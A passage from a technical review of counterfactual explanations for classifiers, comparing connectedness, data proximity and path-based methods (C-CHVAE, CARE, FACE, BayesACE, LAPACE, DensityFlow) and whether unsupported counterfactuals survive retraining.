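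Gemou and colleagues count a change as supported if it ends close to training examples of the new class, which is a form of data proximity. Connectedness would not distinguish their cases, because the region for each class is convex in the space of embeddings, as with logistic regression. One correctly classified training example is therefore connected to every counterfactual in its region, including those they call unsupported.

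## Paths that must follow the data

If the whole region where a model predicts a class is one connected piece supported by training data, connectedness excludes no counterfactual in that class, however unrealistic. Researchers who want realistic counterfactuals have therefore looked for data paths, whose steps must be observed cases or lie where data are dense. A data path is more restricted in where it can go than a path of constant prediction. But most methods that look for data paths do not check whether the prediction stays the same along the path, so a counterfactual can have either kind of path without the other.

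### Searching a compressed version of the data

*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, by Martin Pawelczyk, Klaus Broelemann and Gjergji Kasneci, adopts both of Laugel's criteria, data proximity and connectedness, and calls a counterfactual that meets both "faithful". Their method, C-CHVAE, looks for faithful counterfactuals with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each case into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into a case. Training makes nearby codes decode to similar cases, so most codes near Alice's should decode to applications that look like those in the bank's records.

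The search has three steps:

1. Encode the original case *x* as a latent code *z*.
2. Sample codes at random from a thin shell around *z*, decode them, and ask the classifier for the class of each decoded case.
3. If no class has changed, move the shell outwards and repeat. Otherwise, return the decoded case whose code is closest to *z*.

Growing Spheres does much the same in the feature space itself, where many points resemble no applicant. C-CHVAE stops searching once its codes leave the range of the training data's codes, and reports that it found no counterfactual consistent with the data. Features that Alice cannot change, such as her age, keep their values but also influence the search, so a 22-year-old gets suggestions typical of people her age.

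Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 10,000 artificial points in three round clusters. The classifier predicts the positive class whenever the second feature is above 6, which is also the true rule. For cases in the lower-right cluster, Growing Spheres and AR, a method for linear classifiers, change only the second feature, so their counterfactuals fall in the upper-right corner, where there are no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals lie inside the clusters.

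The counterfactuals in the corner fail only on data proximity. They still satisfy Laugel's definition. The positive region is the half-plane above 6, which is convex, and the classifier correctly labels every positive training point, so each of those points justifies the counterfactuals in the corner.

C-CHVAE can also fail by accepting a counterfactual that depends on a classifier error. The autoencoder learns where the data lie, but not what the classifier predicts there. In the iris example, a forest predicts the wrong species in a small square among the training flowers. The decoder could produce a flower with ordinary measurements inside that square, and the search would accept it because the prediction has changed and the flower looks real.

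### Connectedness scores for linear classifiers

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared C-CHVAE with AR, Growing Spheres and HCLS on two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers ran into financial distress within two years, and HELOC covers US homeowners who applied for a line of credit. On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE led by up to 20 percentage points on an outlier score. It also had the best connectedness score, and its lead grew at large values of *ε*. On HELOC, it beat the other three on both measures at every setting.

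These connectedness scores cannot refer to paths of constant prediction. For AR, Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE, the classifier was a logistic regression on both datasets. Each class then has a single convex region, and all three methods should score 100% whatever the value of *ε*, as long as the classifier gets at least one training point of the desired class right. If C-CHVAE beat the other two, they must have scored less than that. (HCLS used a support vector machine, with a Gaussian kernel on Give Me Some Credit and a linear one on HELOC. Only with the Gaussian kernel could unsupported regions have lowered its score.)

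Pawelczyk and colleagues' formula for connectedness allows a chain to pass through any point in the feature space, as Laugel's does. But they describe connectedness in their text as closeness to correctly classified observations, which fits the scores better. Perhaps they looked for chains made of training points.

Such a chain would add nothing to a check on distance. Suppose that every point after *e* must be a correctly classified training point of the class of *e*. The first step then leads to a training point less than *ε* away, which can already justify *e*, so the rest of the chain is superfluous. Let *a*₀ again be the closest correctly classified training point of that class. A chain exists exactly when

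*d*(*e*, *a*₀) < *ε*.

This is data proximity with a fixed limit. It would explain why the scores differ between methods even when the classifier is linear, and why a method that stays close to the data scores best.

Faithfulness has a price, which Pawelczyk and colleagues measure by how far a change moves someone through the population. Let *Q*ₖ(*v*) be the percentage of people whose value for feature *k* is at most *v*. The total shift is

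Σ |*Q*ₖ(*e*ₖ) − *Q*ₖ(*x*ₖ)|, summed over the features *k* that can change,

and the maximum shift is the largest single term. In an invented example, an explanation asks a 22-year-old without a degree to raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and to cut her other loans from five to two. The first change takes her from the 40th to the 95th percentile and the second from the 85th to the 65th. The total shift is 75 points and the maximum is 55.

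On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals had larger total and maximum shifts than those of the other methods. On HELOC, it was mainly the maximum shift that was larger. The three clusters suggest a reason, since a case in the lower-right cluster can reach the empty corner by changing one feature but has to change both features to reach real positive cases.

### Clusters of training data as a search objective

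CARE, the method by Rasouli and Yu, makes connectedness a goal of the search. Laugel's test clusters points sampled from the feature space, but CARE clusters training data. It fits one HDBSCAN model per class to the training points that the classifier labels correctly. A candidate scores 1 if the model for its class assigns it to a cluster and 0 if the model treats it as noise.

A genetic algorithm then searches for candidates that do well on this score and on several others, including distance from *x*, the number of changed features and whether the candidate is an outlier. HDBSCAN forms clusters only where several points lie close together, so one nearby training point is not enough. This makes CARE's test stricter than one that requires only a chain of training points.

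But the test still ignores what the classifier predicts between the training points. In the one-dimensional bank, the successful applicants at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.98 form one cluster if we link points up to 0.3 apart. The unconnected counterfactual at 1.1 is 0.12 from the applicant at 0.98, so it joins the cluster and scores 1. The connected counterfactual at −10 is noise and scores 0. HDBSCAN would set its own linking distance and need more data than this, but any distance from 0.3 up to 10.2 gives the same two wrong scores.

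Rasouli and Yu ran CARE with and without its two "soundness" objectives, which favor candidate counterfactuals that are not outliers and that belong to a cluster. They explained 500 predictions of whether someone earns more than $50,000, using the Adult Income dataset, and 100 predictions of Boston house prices. The model in both tests was a gradient boosting machine.

| Data | Soundness objectives | Share in a cluster | Share not outliers | Distance from *x* | Features changed |
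|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Off | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 1.72 |
| Adult Income | On | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 3.04 |
| Boston | Off | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 2.25 |
| Boston | On | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.75 |

The objectives clearly work as intended, but they more than double the distance from *x* and increase the number of features changed. C-CHVAE involves the same kind of trade-off.

Rasouli and Yu then compared CARE with two other methods on three datasets, using neural networks as the classifiers. DiCE is designed to produce a varied set of counterfactuals, and CFPrototype guides its counterfactuals towards training data of the desired class. Between 95% and 100% of CARE's counterfactuals belonged to a cluster, compared with 3% to 36% for CFPrototype and 1% to 7% for DiCE. CARE was likely to score highest because it searches for counterfactuals that belong to a cluster. The low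 scores of the other two methods suggest that falling outside a cluster is probably much more common than lacking a path of constant prediction. In Laugel's tests, even the worst method on the worst dataset had such a path for 30% of its counterfactuals, though the methods and classifiers differ too much for a direct comparison.

Belonging to a cluster does not make a counterfactual coherent, either. For a divorced woman who works in sales, CARE with the soundness objectives proposed that she become a married executive, work 50 hours a week and be a "husband". Each value is common among high earners, but "husband" contradicts her recorded sex, which the counterfactual left unchanged. CARE has a separate objective to prevent such mismatches.

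### Paths that start at the original case

A counterfactual may lie among many successful applicants and still be out of Alice's reach. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which may be hard to do without first gaining skills. It looks for a path from the original case *x* to the counterfactual *e* that is fairly short and stays where data are dense. This path has to cross the decision boundary because *x* and *e* have different predictions. It is a route that a person might take, while Laugel's path, from *e* to a training point, shows that the prediction at *e* has support.

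FACE measures a path *γ* by a length that depends on the density of the data, *p*:

*L*(*γ*) = ∫ *w*(*p*(*γ*(*t*))) |*γ*′(*t*)| d*t*.

The function *w* weights each unit of distance more heavily where the density is lower. Poyiadzi and colleagues use *w*(*p*) = −log *p* in their experiments. This weight is positive only for densities below 1, and FACE assumes that the density estimate stays between 0 and 1.

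Computing the best path through the whole feature space would be hard, so FACE approximates it with a graph:

1. Make every training point a node, and link two nodes if they are at most *ε* apart. Leave out links that represent impossible changes, such as growing younger.
2. Give each link a cost, which is its length multiplied by *w* of the estimated density at its midpoint.
3. Mark as candidates the nodes to which the classifier assigns the desired class with enough confidence, and where the density is high enough.
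4. Find the candidate with the cheapest route from *x*, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths in a network.

Two variants avoid estimating the density. They calculate the weight of a link from its length and either *ε* or the number of neighbours each node is linked to.

In a small example with two features, Alice is at (0, 0), and two refused applicants, P and Q, are at (1.5, 0) and (3, 0). The candidates are two successful applicants, C at (0, 2) and D at (4.5, 0). With *ε* = 2.2, the graph has four links. Suppose that data are dense from Alice to D but sparse between Alice and C.

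| Link | Length | Density at the midpoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to C | 2 | 0.01 | 9.21 |
| Alice to P | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.41 |
| P to Q | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.41 |
| Q to D | 1.5 | 0.2 | 2.41 |

The route to D has a total weight of 7.24, so FACE chooses D, although C is less than half as far from Alice. The sparse stretch adds weight to the route to C but does not block it. If the density at the midpoint of the link to C were 0.03 instead of 0.01, the link's weight would be 7.01 and FACE would choose C. Only a limit on link length (*ε*) below 2 would rule C out altogether.

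FACE always returns a real case as the counterfactual. If the classifier is right about D, then D serves as its own justification and meets Laugel's definition without a path to any other case. But Poyiadzi and colleagues select candidates by predicted class, confidence and density, and never compare the prediction with the recorded class. FACE could therefore return Carla, the refused applicant whom the classifier wrongly accepts, as Alice's counterfactual. If Carla is the only applicant in her piece of the "grant" region, she is an unconnected counterfactual, even though a good data path leads to her.

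The route itself provides no evidence of connectedness. FACE does not check the classifier's predictions between the nodes, and the predictions at the nodes may change more than once along the route. This may not matter to someone who plans to follow the route, since only their last application has to succeed.

Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrate FACE but do not measure how well it works. On an artificial dataset with two features, they tried a version that links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours within *ε*. It found no counterfactual with *k* = 2 and *ε* = 0.25, a good one with *k* = 4 and *ε* = 0.35, and one they call bad with *k* = 10 and *ε* = 0.80. A user who loosens the settings to get a result therefore has to know when to stop. They also applied FACE to two handwritten zeros from MNIST, with eight as the desired class. The paths passed through a series of other zeros before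 reaching an eight.

Later researchers have sometimes used FACE without its routes. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which compares methods that recommend a sequence of actions, takes only the endpoint from FACE and applies the necessary changes in random order. The comparison therefore does little to test the value of following the data. The experiments also use only part of the training data, because the memory the software needs for the graph grows with the square of the number of points.

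Counterfactuals from other methods often have no feasible link to any point in such a graph. Fragkathoulas et al. (2024) extend FACE in *FACEGroup*, which finds a small set of counterfactuals for a whole group of people. They added the counterfactuals of two rival methods, AReS and GLOBE-CE, to their graph for the Adult Income data and counted how many had at least one feasible link. Without restrictions on which changes are feasible, 52% of those from AReS and 85% of those from GLOBE-CE did. With all the restrictions in place, the shares fell to 16% and 0.2%. FACEGroup, which takes its counterfactuals from the graph, reached 100% in both cases. The results therefore depend heavily on which changes a person decides to allow in the graph.

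### Planning a path over an estimated density

FACE requires the training data for every explanation, and each explanation reveals a real person's record. It also searches only routes that go from one training point to another. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025), in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning*, use the data once to fit a density model and then search the whole feature space. They use path planning, a robotics technique for steering a robot around obstacles, and treat areas where data are sparse as the obstacles.

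The main version, BayesACE, estimates the density with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre is a linear function of the features it depends on, with separate settings for each class. A second version, DAACE, uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution until it fits the data. The flow is more accurate but harder to inspect.

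A path consists of straight segments from *x* through *v* intermediate points to *e*. With *n* features, the search must find *n*(*v* + 1) numbers, since *x* is fixed. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 paths and improves them over at most 1,000 generations. It minimises FACE's objective, the integral of −log *p* along the path, but only accepts endpoints where the density and the probability of the desired class are high enough. A penalty setting increases the objective for paths through sparse areas.

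To test the method on data with a known density, Valero-Leal and colleagues fitted a density to each of 15 standard datasets and drew new data from it. They could then score any path using the true density. Each method produced 5,400 counterfactuals. DAACE found better-scoring paths than FACE, even when FACE could use the true density to weight its links. BayesACE and FACE performed about equally overall, but BayesACE did better when the penalty was low, and FACE, using the more accurate flow, did better when it was high.

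In the comparison, FACE used a graph of 1,000 points from each dataset, with no limit on the length of a link. The limit was removed for fairness, leaving the penalty to discourage long jumps across sparse areas. Part of DAACE's advantage may therefore come from being able to stop anywhere, while FACE could stop only at one of the 1,000 points.

Across all settings, one intermediate point was usually enough for the best paths. At the lowest penalty, both versions did best with no intermediate points, going straight from *x* to *e*. At that setting, requiring a path to follow the data therefore has little effect on its shape, although the density still influences which endpoint the search chooses. The user sets the penalty, which determines how strong the requirement is. Valero-Leal and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is hard to control and that users may have to try several values.

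Connectedness is less certain here than with FACE, because the endpoint does not have to be a real case. In these experiments, the density model also supplies the class probabilities, so the counterfactuals explain that model's own classifications. Explaining a separate random forest would require computing the forest's prediction at *e*, and a high density at *e* would not show that *e* lies outside an isolated square.

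Valero-Leal and colleagues also applied BayesACE to environmental quality in 3,142 US counties. They divided the counties into seven categories and looked for changes that would move a county up two categories. For Los Angeles County, BayesACE's counterfactual lowered an index of social conditions by 1.9, while FACE's raised it by 0.6. They infer that FACE's proposal might be unrealistic, because BayesACE's path had a lower cost. But the cost reflects how common each combination of conditions is among existing counties, and a density estimate cannot distinguish a combination that is impossible from one that is rare because nobody has tried to bring it about.

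### Latent paths to typical cases

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) combines latent codes with paths. Its method, LAPACE, trains an autoencoder on the data and the classifier's predictions. It arranges the latent codes in clusters, with several reserved for each predicted class. The centre of each cluster decodes to a typical case of its class, such as one kind of successful applicant.

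To explain a prediction, LAPACE encodes *x* as *z*ₓ and draws a straight line to the centre *z*_c of each cluster that belongs to the desired class:

*z*(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*) *z*ₓ + *τ* *z*_c, for *τ* from 0 to 1.

The method decodes a series of points on each line and runs the classifier on them. The straight line between codes usually becomes a curve in the feature space. The user can pick the first decoded case with the desired prediction, which tends to be closest to *x*, or one farther along, which is more typical of the class. At the end of the line, everyone receives the same few typical cases, however different their applications were.

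In an example with handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues drew three paths from an image of a 5 to different styles of 7. On two of the paths, the images looked like a 9 before they became a 7, and on the third they looked like a 3. A path from *x* may therefore pass through a third class. Laugel's definition forbids this for the path from *e* to a training point but does not restrict the path from *x* to *e*.

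The main tests used four tabular datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each. The autoencoder had five clusters per class, and the classifier put every decoded cluster centre in the intended class. LAPACE had the best outlier scores of the eight methods and variants, but methods based on nearest neighbours produced counterfactuals closer to *x*. On the two datasets with only numerical features, Jiang and colleagues also examined whole paths. The Local Outlier Factor stayed near 1 throughout, so the decoded cases looked typical even before they crossed the boundary.

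To check how realistic the autoencoder's output was, they trained one new classifier on real data and another on synthetic data from the autoencoder, then tested both on real data. With only numerical features, the classifier trained on synthetic data was at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate. On the Adult Income dataset, which has seven categorical features, it was about 13 points less accurate. The latent paths may therefore follow the real data less closely on this dataset, even though the outlier scores remained good.

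Jiang and colleagues also added constraints on up to five features and counted how often a path contained at least one valid counterfactual that met them all. LAPACE succeeded for every test case. Two kinds of path to FACE's counterfactual succeeded for 74% to 92% and for 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and classifier. One was a straight line from *x*, and the other moved greedily from one nearby training point to the next. Neither was the route found by FACE's shortest-path search, so the result is not evidence against that search.

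Of the methods that start at *x*, LAPACE comes closest to testing connectedness. If the classifier assigns the desired class to the first counterfactual on a path and to everything after it, the rest of the path is a path of constant prediction from that counterfactual to the typical case at the end. Anyone who can query the classifier could check whether this condition holds. Jiang and colleagues found that the probability of the desired class grew along the paths, which makes the condition likely to hold, but they do not report how often a single path left the class again.

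However, the typical case at the end of the path is synthetic, and Laugel's definition requires a training point with the right recorded class. Because the autoencoder learns from the classifier's predictions, not the records, a cluster might even represent applicants whom the classifier wrongly accepts. Completing the test would require extending the path from the typical case to a correctly classified training point, which is probably easy when the cluster contains many such points.

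For images, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) replaces the straight latent line with a geodesic, the shortest path under a chosen measure of distance. The measure comes from vision models that are robust to adversarial changes. It treats as long any step that exploits a classifier's weaknesses, so the shortest path should pass through realistic images. On three image datasets, the method did better than its competitors and revealed failures that go undetected under standard measures of distance. Like FACE, it aims for realism along the path from *x* to *e*, not support for the prediction at *e*.

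### The definitions side by side

The table lists chains of training points separately because C-CHVAE's connectedness scores seem to rely on them. It has no entry for C-CHVAE's search because that search does not require a path.

| Definition or method | Path starts at | Path ends at | What it may pass through | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laugel's connectedness | The counterfactual | A correctly classified training point of its class | Any points with the same prediction, including empty space | The counterfactual is in the same piece of the prediction region as a supporting example |
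| Chain of training points | The counterfactual | A correctly classified training point of its class | Other such points, in steps shorter than *ε* | A supporting example is less than *ε* away |
| CARE | The counterfactual | A cluster of correctly classified training points of its class | Gaps between neighbouring points, whatever the classifier predicts there | A score of 1 means that the counterfactual belongs to a group of real cases |
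| FACE | The original case | A training point with the desired prediction | Training points joined by feasible links, with any predictions | The counterfactual is a real case that feasible steps can reach, but its recorded class may be wrong |
| BayesACE and DAACE | The original case | Any point with enough density and class probability | Any points, at a cost that rises as data become sparse | The endpoint meets both thresholds under the density model |
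| LAPACE | The original case | A synthetic typical case of the desired class | Decoded cases, including cases of a third class | The endpoint has the desired prediction if the classifier accepts the typical case |

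## Whether unsupported regions survive retraining

Laugel's definition involves only one fitted classifier, but calling a prediction an artifact suggests that other classifiers would often predict differently. If the bank's classifier grants a loan at *e* only because of how it was fitted, an equally accurate classifier trained on the same data should often refuse the loan there. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* describes unjustified explanations as artifacts of a non-robust classifier, which may be true but does not follow from Laugel's definition.

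A researcher could test whether unconnected regions are artifacts of the classifier by retraining it many times and checking which class each new version assigns to the counterfactual *e*. If the regions are artifacts, unconnected counterfactuals should change class more often than otherwise similar connected ones. Equal rates would count against the claim. A high rate among unconnected counterfactuals would not confirm it alone, because connected ones might change class just as often.

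Whether a region survives also depends on what the retraining changes. A support vector machine has no random element, so retraining it on the same data reproduces every unsupported region exactly. Even a new sample may not remove a region that comes from the algorithm itself. With a narrow kernel, for example, the model assigns the empty space around the data to the larger class, and it will do so again for almost any sample with similar class sizes. A fair test therefore has to vary the random seed, the training sample and the learning algorithm.

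### Why equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that several models predict about equally well overall but disagree on individual cases. As Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, points out, a change that satisfies one such model may fail to satisfy another. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, work with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose loss (its total error on the data) exceeds that of a reference model by at most a small amount. The validity of a counterfactual under model change is then

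*V*(*e*) = the probability that a model drawn at random from the set assigns *e* to the desired class.

Models can differ most where data are sparse, because training penalises errors only at the training points. To make this precise, Ganesh and colleagues define *η*(*e*) as the amount by which the loss falls if a model switches from "refuse" to "grant" at *e* and changes nothing else. They prove that *V*(*e*) rises with *η*(*e*) until *V*(*e*) reaches 1, if the models are flexible enough to fit any labelling of the training data and the set of models is large enough to allow the switch.

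At a point *e* with no training data, the switch does not affect the training loss, so *η*(*e*) = 0. Every model in the set can then be paired with another that differs from it only at *e*, so *V*(*e*) is one half. This holds for every empty point, connected or not. Real learning algorithms extend predictions from nearby training points rather than drawing models from the set at random, so *V* can differ between empty points. The theorem does not show whether these differences are related to connectedness.

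Models can agree even where data are sparse. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who is exceptionally good in every respect. She may resemble nobody in the data, yet most models would accept her.

### Early results for tree ensembles

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) suggested that counterfactuals in regions with real data might survive model changes better than others. Soon afterward, experiments on tree ensembles showed that the relationship was less simple.

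In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) trained random forests of 100 trees, found the nearest counterfactuals by exact optimisation, and then trained a second forest on the same data with new random choices. The share of counterfactuals that kept their class in the second forest ranged from 17% to 92% across eight datasets, with an average of 48%.

The voting rule explains why the average is close to one half. Let *p* be the probability that a newly trained tree votes "grant" at *e*. The trees are independent once the data are fixed, so the number of "grant" votes among *N* trees follows a binomial distribution with parameters *N* and *p*. The nearest counterfactual gets barely half the votes of the original forest, so *p* is probably near one half, and the new forest has a roughly even chance of deciding "grant". Adding trees does not help, but requiring a larger share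 of the votes raised survival on all the datasets, with one of them needing an extra safety margin.

By the same calculation, retraining with new seeds has limited power to expose unsupported regions. With 100 trees, a new forest grants the loan about 98% of the time if *p* = 0.6 and about 3% of the time if *p* = 0.4. An unsupported region where *p* is well above one half will therefore reappear almost every time a large forest is retrained on the same data. Such a region isn't an accident of one fit, but it is still an artifact in the sense that no training example supports it.

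Forel and colleagues call the counterfactuals that fail "artifacts of the random training procedure", but they did not test whether these were connected to the training data. They did test two ways of keeping counterfactuals close to the data: isolation forests, which flag points that random splits easily separate from the rest, and a penalty based on the Local Outlier Factor. Both moved the counterfactuals farther from *x*, but neither made them robust, probably because the search still minimised distance from *x* and so stopped as soon as enough trees voted for the target class.

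When Dutta and colleagues retrained an XGBoost model on German credit data with one training point left out, about 27% of the counterfactuals from two methods that look for the closest one became invalid. In a harder test on HELOC, a home-loan dataset, they trained two XGBoost models, one on each half of the training data, with one setting changed between them. When they used the nearest training point that the first model accepts as the counterfactual, only 35% to 39% of these points kept their class under the second model, depending on the distance measure.

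This is the closest thing to direct evidence about connected counterfactuals in tree ensembles, and it shows that being close to the data was neither sufficient nor necessary for surviving retraining. Most of these counterfactuals were probably connected, since a correctly classified training point counts as connected to itself, but they still failed. Dutta and colleagues selected the points by predicted class and do not report how many predictions were correct. When they required a score of at least 0.8 from the first model, every counterfactual survived, even though the outlier check flagged 60% to 85% of them.

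RobX samples 1,000 points around a counterfactual *e* and computes the model's average score on them minus the standard deviation of the scores. It moves *e* towards a training point for which this value is high, until the value for *e* is high too. On HELOC, at least 99.8% of the resulting counterfactuals survived retraining. A small pocket surrounded by refusals would get a low value, so RobX would tend to move *e* out of it. But a large unsupported region with uniformly high scores would get a high value, so *e* would stay there.

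### DensityFlow

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces DensityFlow, which trains a neural network to move cases out of sparse areas. DensityFlow moves each case through the feature space itself, unlike C-CHVAE and LAPACE, which search among compressed codes.

To learn where data are dense, DensityFlow adds artificial points, drawn uniformly from a box around the data, and trains a classifier to recognise them as an extra "noise" class. Before converting its outputs to probabilities, this classifier gives each class a raw score, *s*. With ideal training, the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities. For a desired class *c*, Bayes' rule then gives

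*S*(*e*) = *s*_c(*e*) − *s*_noise(*e*) = log *p*(*e* | *c*) + constant.

The noise has the same density everywhere in the box, so only the density of class *c* varies with *e*. Being close to refused applicants therefore does not improve the score, unlike in the outlier checks of ACE and CounterFlowNet.

A second network assigns a velocity to each point and time. Starting at *x* and following these velocities for a fixed time leads to *e*. Training penalises long or fast movement, a wrong class at *e*, and a density score at *e* below a threshold. Tan and colleagues also tried applying the density penalty along the whole path, which made little difference on three of four datasets and raised validity on the fourth. To work with a set of black-box models, DensityFlow queries them at the points it has generated and adjusts its own classifier to match their average output.

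They tested it with seven classifiers, including a random forest, a support vector machine and neural networks. The table shows the average percentage of the seven that assigned the desired class on each of the four real datasets.

| Dataset | DensityFlow | Without the density score | Without adjusting to the seven classifiers | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 90.1 | 81.5 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
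| Recidivism | 72.9 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 61.0 |
| HELOC | 75.7 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| Blood donation | 66.2 | 49.5 | 53.1 | 50.9 |

The density score adds between 4 and 17 points, though results varied widely between runs. The first column measures agreement among models that DensityFlow had already queried, so the version without adjustment better indicates how its counterfactuals would perform with an unfamiliar model. That version still beat the other methods on three datasets, but by much less on Adult Income.

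DensityFlow also needed fewer queries than the two other black-box methods on the two datasets where Tan and colleagues compared them, and its validity levelled off after a small number of queries. The query count includes training and search but not later checks. Tan and colleagues caution that the methods work too differently for the comparison to show which is best overall.

The theory behind DensityFlow assumes that models disagree less where the desired class is denser. Tan and colleagues found that disagreement in the least dense fifth of cases was 1.6 to 2.0 times that in the densest fifth. But the rank correlation between low density and disagreement was only about 0.2 on each of the four datasets, so density leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

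### Failures that connectedness cannot explain

Ganesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study, with 7,020 experiments on 39 datasets using logistic regression and small neural networks. In each experiment, they generated counterfactuals for a model trained on one half of the data, then trained 100 models on resamples from the other half and kept those with similar loss. On most datasets, counterfactuals survived more often where successful cases were denser relative to unsuccessful ones. However, the researchers varied density by changing the method and how cautious it was. A more cautious method also tends to move counterfactuals away from the decision boundary, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of density from the effect of distance to the boundary.

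Jabbari shows how badly counterfactuals can fail even when connectedness is not in doubt. For the Give Me Some Credit data, Jabbari's method found counterfactuals that all 24 linear models in a set accepted. When Jabbari drew 50 more linear models of similar accuracy, not one of the counterfactuals satisfied all 50. Because the models were linear, the counterfactuals were connected in each of the original 24 that got at least one training point of the desired class right. (The standard is strict, since a single refusal among the 50 counts as failure.)

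Neural networks gave similar results. For each case, Jabbari looked for the nearest point that 12 small networks all accepted. At most 2% of these points were accepted by all 50 new networks, which had different starting weights and used different subsets of the features. Jabbari's method instead maximises the lowest score from any of the 12 networks, within a limit on distance. At the larger limit, 92% of its counterfactuals on the recidivism data were accepted by the original networks and 90% by the new ones. On the German credit data, the share fell from 94% to 20%, so even a high score from known models does not guarantee acceptance by new ones.

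The geometric study by Gemou and colleagues helps explain why the position of the boundary matters so much. They searched within a limited distance for a change of prediction, then repeated the search after retraining the linear classifier on the same embeddings, changing only its random starting weights. Across 23 combinations of dataset and encoder (the network that produces the embeddings), the share of successful searches typically varied by about 22 percentage points between versions of the classifier. In the most extreme combination, it varied by 59 points while accuracy varied by only 2.

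Two distances from the original embedding helped predict search success. One is the approximate distance to the decision boundary, calculated by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by how fast that gap changes. The other is the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target class. Boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding the distance to examples improved the predictions further. Stronger regularisation moved the boundary farther away and made searches fail more often, with almost no effect on accuracy.

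Unsupported regions cannot account for this variation, because the classifiers are linear. The study also ran a new search for each classifier, so it measures how easily a counterfactual can be found, not whether an existing one survives.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have compared how often connected and unconnected counterfactuals survive retraining. Ganesh et al., Tan et al. and Gemou et al. measure density or closeness to training examples. Dutta et al. and Forel et al. use outlier checks, and Jabbari measures neither density nor connectedness.

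Such an experiment could start with random forests on datasets with only a few features, where the sampling test for connectedness is most reliable. The researcher would match each unconnected counterfactual with a connected one that has about the same data proximity, distance to the decision boundary and predicted score. The researcher would then retrain with new seeds, then with new samples, and then with other algorithms of similar accuracy, and compare how often the counterfactuals in each group keep their class.

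Connected and unconnected counterfactuals need to be matched on distance to the decision boundary. Every point in a small pocket is close to a boundary, so without matching, unconnected counterfactuals would fail more often than the average connected one even if connectedness itself made no difference. Detecting a drop in survival from 60% to 50% would take roughly 390 counterfactuals of each kind, and more in practice, because counterfactuals for the same classifier tend to fail together.

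Researchers would also need to repeat the connectedness test after retraining, because an unsupported region can merge with the main region, as one did in the half-moons forest when Laugel limited the depth of the trees. In that case Alice would still get her loan at *e*, but the unsupported region would be gone, so checking only whether *e* keeps its class would not detect the merger.

If unconnected counterfactuals failed more often even after retraining with new seeds, the unsupported regions would be artifacts of one fit. If the difference appeared only with other algorithms, the regions would be artifacts of the learning method. If there were no difference under any kind of retraining, knowing whether a counterfactual is connected would not help Alice judge her chances with the bank's next classifier any better than data proximity, boundary distance and the predicted score already do.

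## Arguments for and against requiring connectedness

No retraining experiment has compared connected and unconnected counterfactuals, so the case for requiring connectedness rests mainly on an argument about what explanations are for. Laugel and colleagues make this argument briefly before defining the criterion, and Laugel's thesis expands on it.

### The argument in steps

The argument has four premises:

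- The training data stand for knowledge that the user already trusts.
- If the prediction stays constant along a path from a correctly classified training point to a counterfactual, the user can extend that trust to the counterfactual.
- A counterfactual without such a path rests on an artifact of the classifier.
- An explanation that rests on an artifact is useless to the user, and may be dangerous.

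The two claims about artifacts are enough to establish that a counterfactual explanation should be connected. If every unconnected counterfactual rests on an artifact, and artifacts make bad explanations, then every good counterfactual explanation is connected, whatever we think of the training data. The claims about trust are meant to show something else, that a connected counterfactual deserves some belief. An example of a connected counterfactual that nobody should trust would therefore refute the claims about trust but not the requirement of connectedness.

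### Whether the training data deserve trust

Laugel's assumption that the training labels are correct matters most where the fewest training examples support a counterfactual. Suppose that 5% of the bank's records are mislabelled at random. If a piece of the "grant" region contains three correctly classified successful applicants, the chance that all three labels are wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If it contains only one, the chance that the label is wrong seems to be 5%.

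The share of one-person pockets that result from wrong labels is probably higher than the share of wrong labels in the training data, because a flexible classifier creates small pockets around wrong labels. Suppose a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier is trained on 1,000 records, 50 of them wrongly labelled, and each wrong record gets its own pocket. If another 50 applicants are genuine exceptions who also get their own pockets, half of the 100 one-person pockets result from errors, but the connectedness criterion counts all of them as supported.

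A defender of connectedness can ask for several supporting examples instead of one, as iJUICE does when it counts connections to the *k* nearest. This guards against scattered errors but not against systematic ones. Asher and colleagues imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a woman with an income of €50,000. The bank tells her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with an income of €100,000, but a man with her income would also have got it. Even if the counterfactual at €100,000 is connected to hundreds of successful applicants, it still hides the bias.

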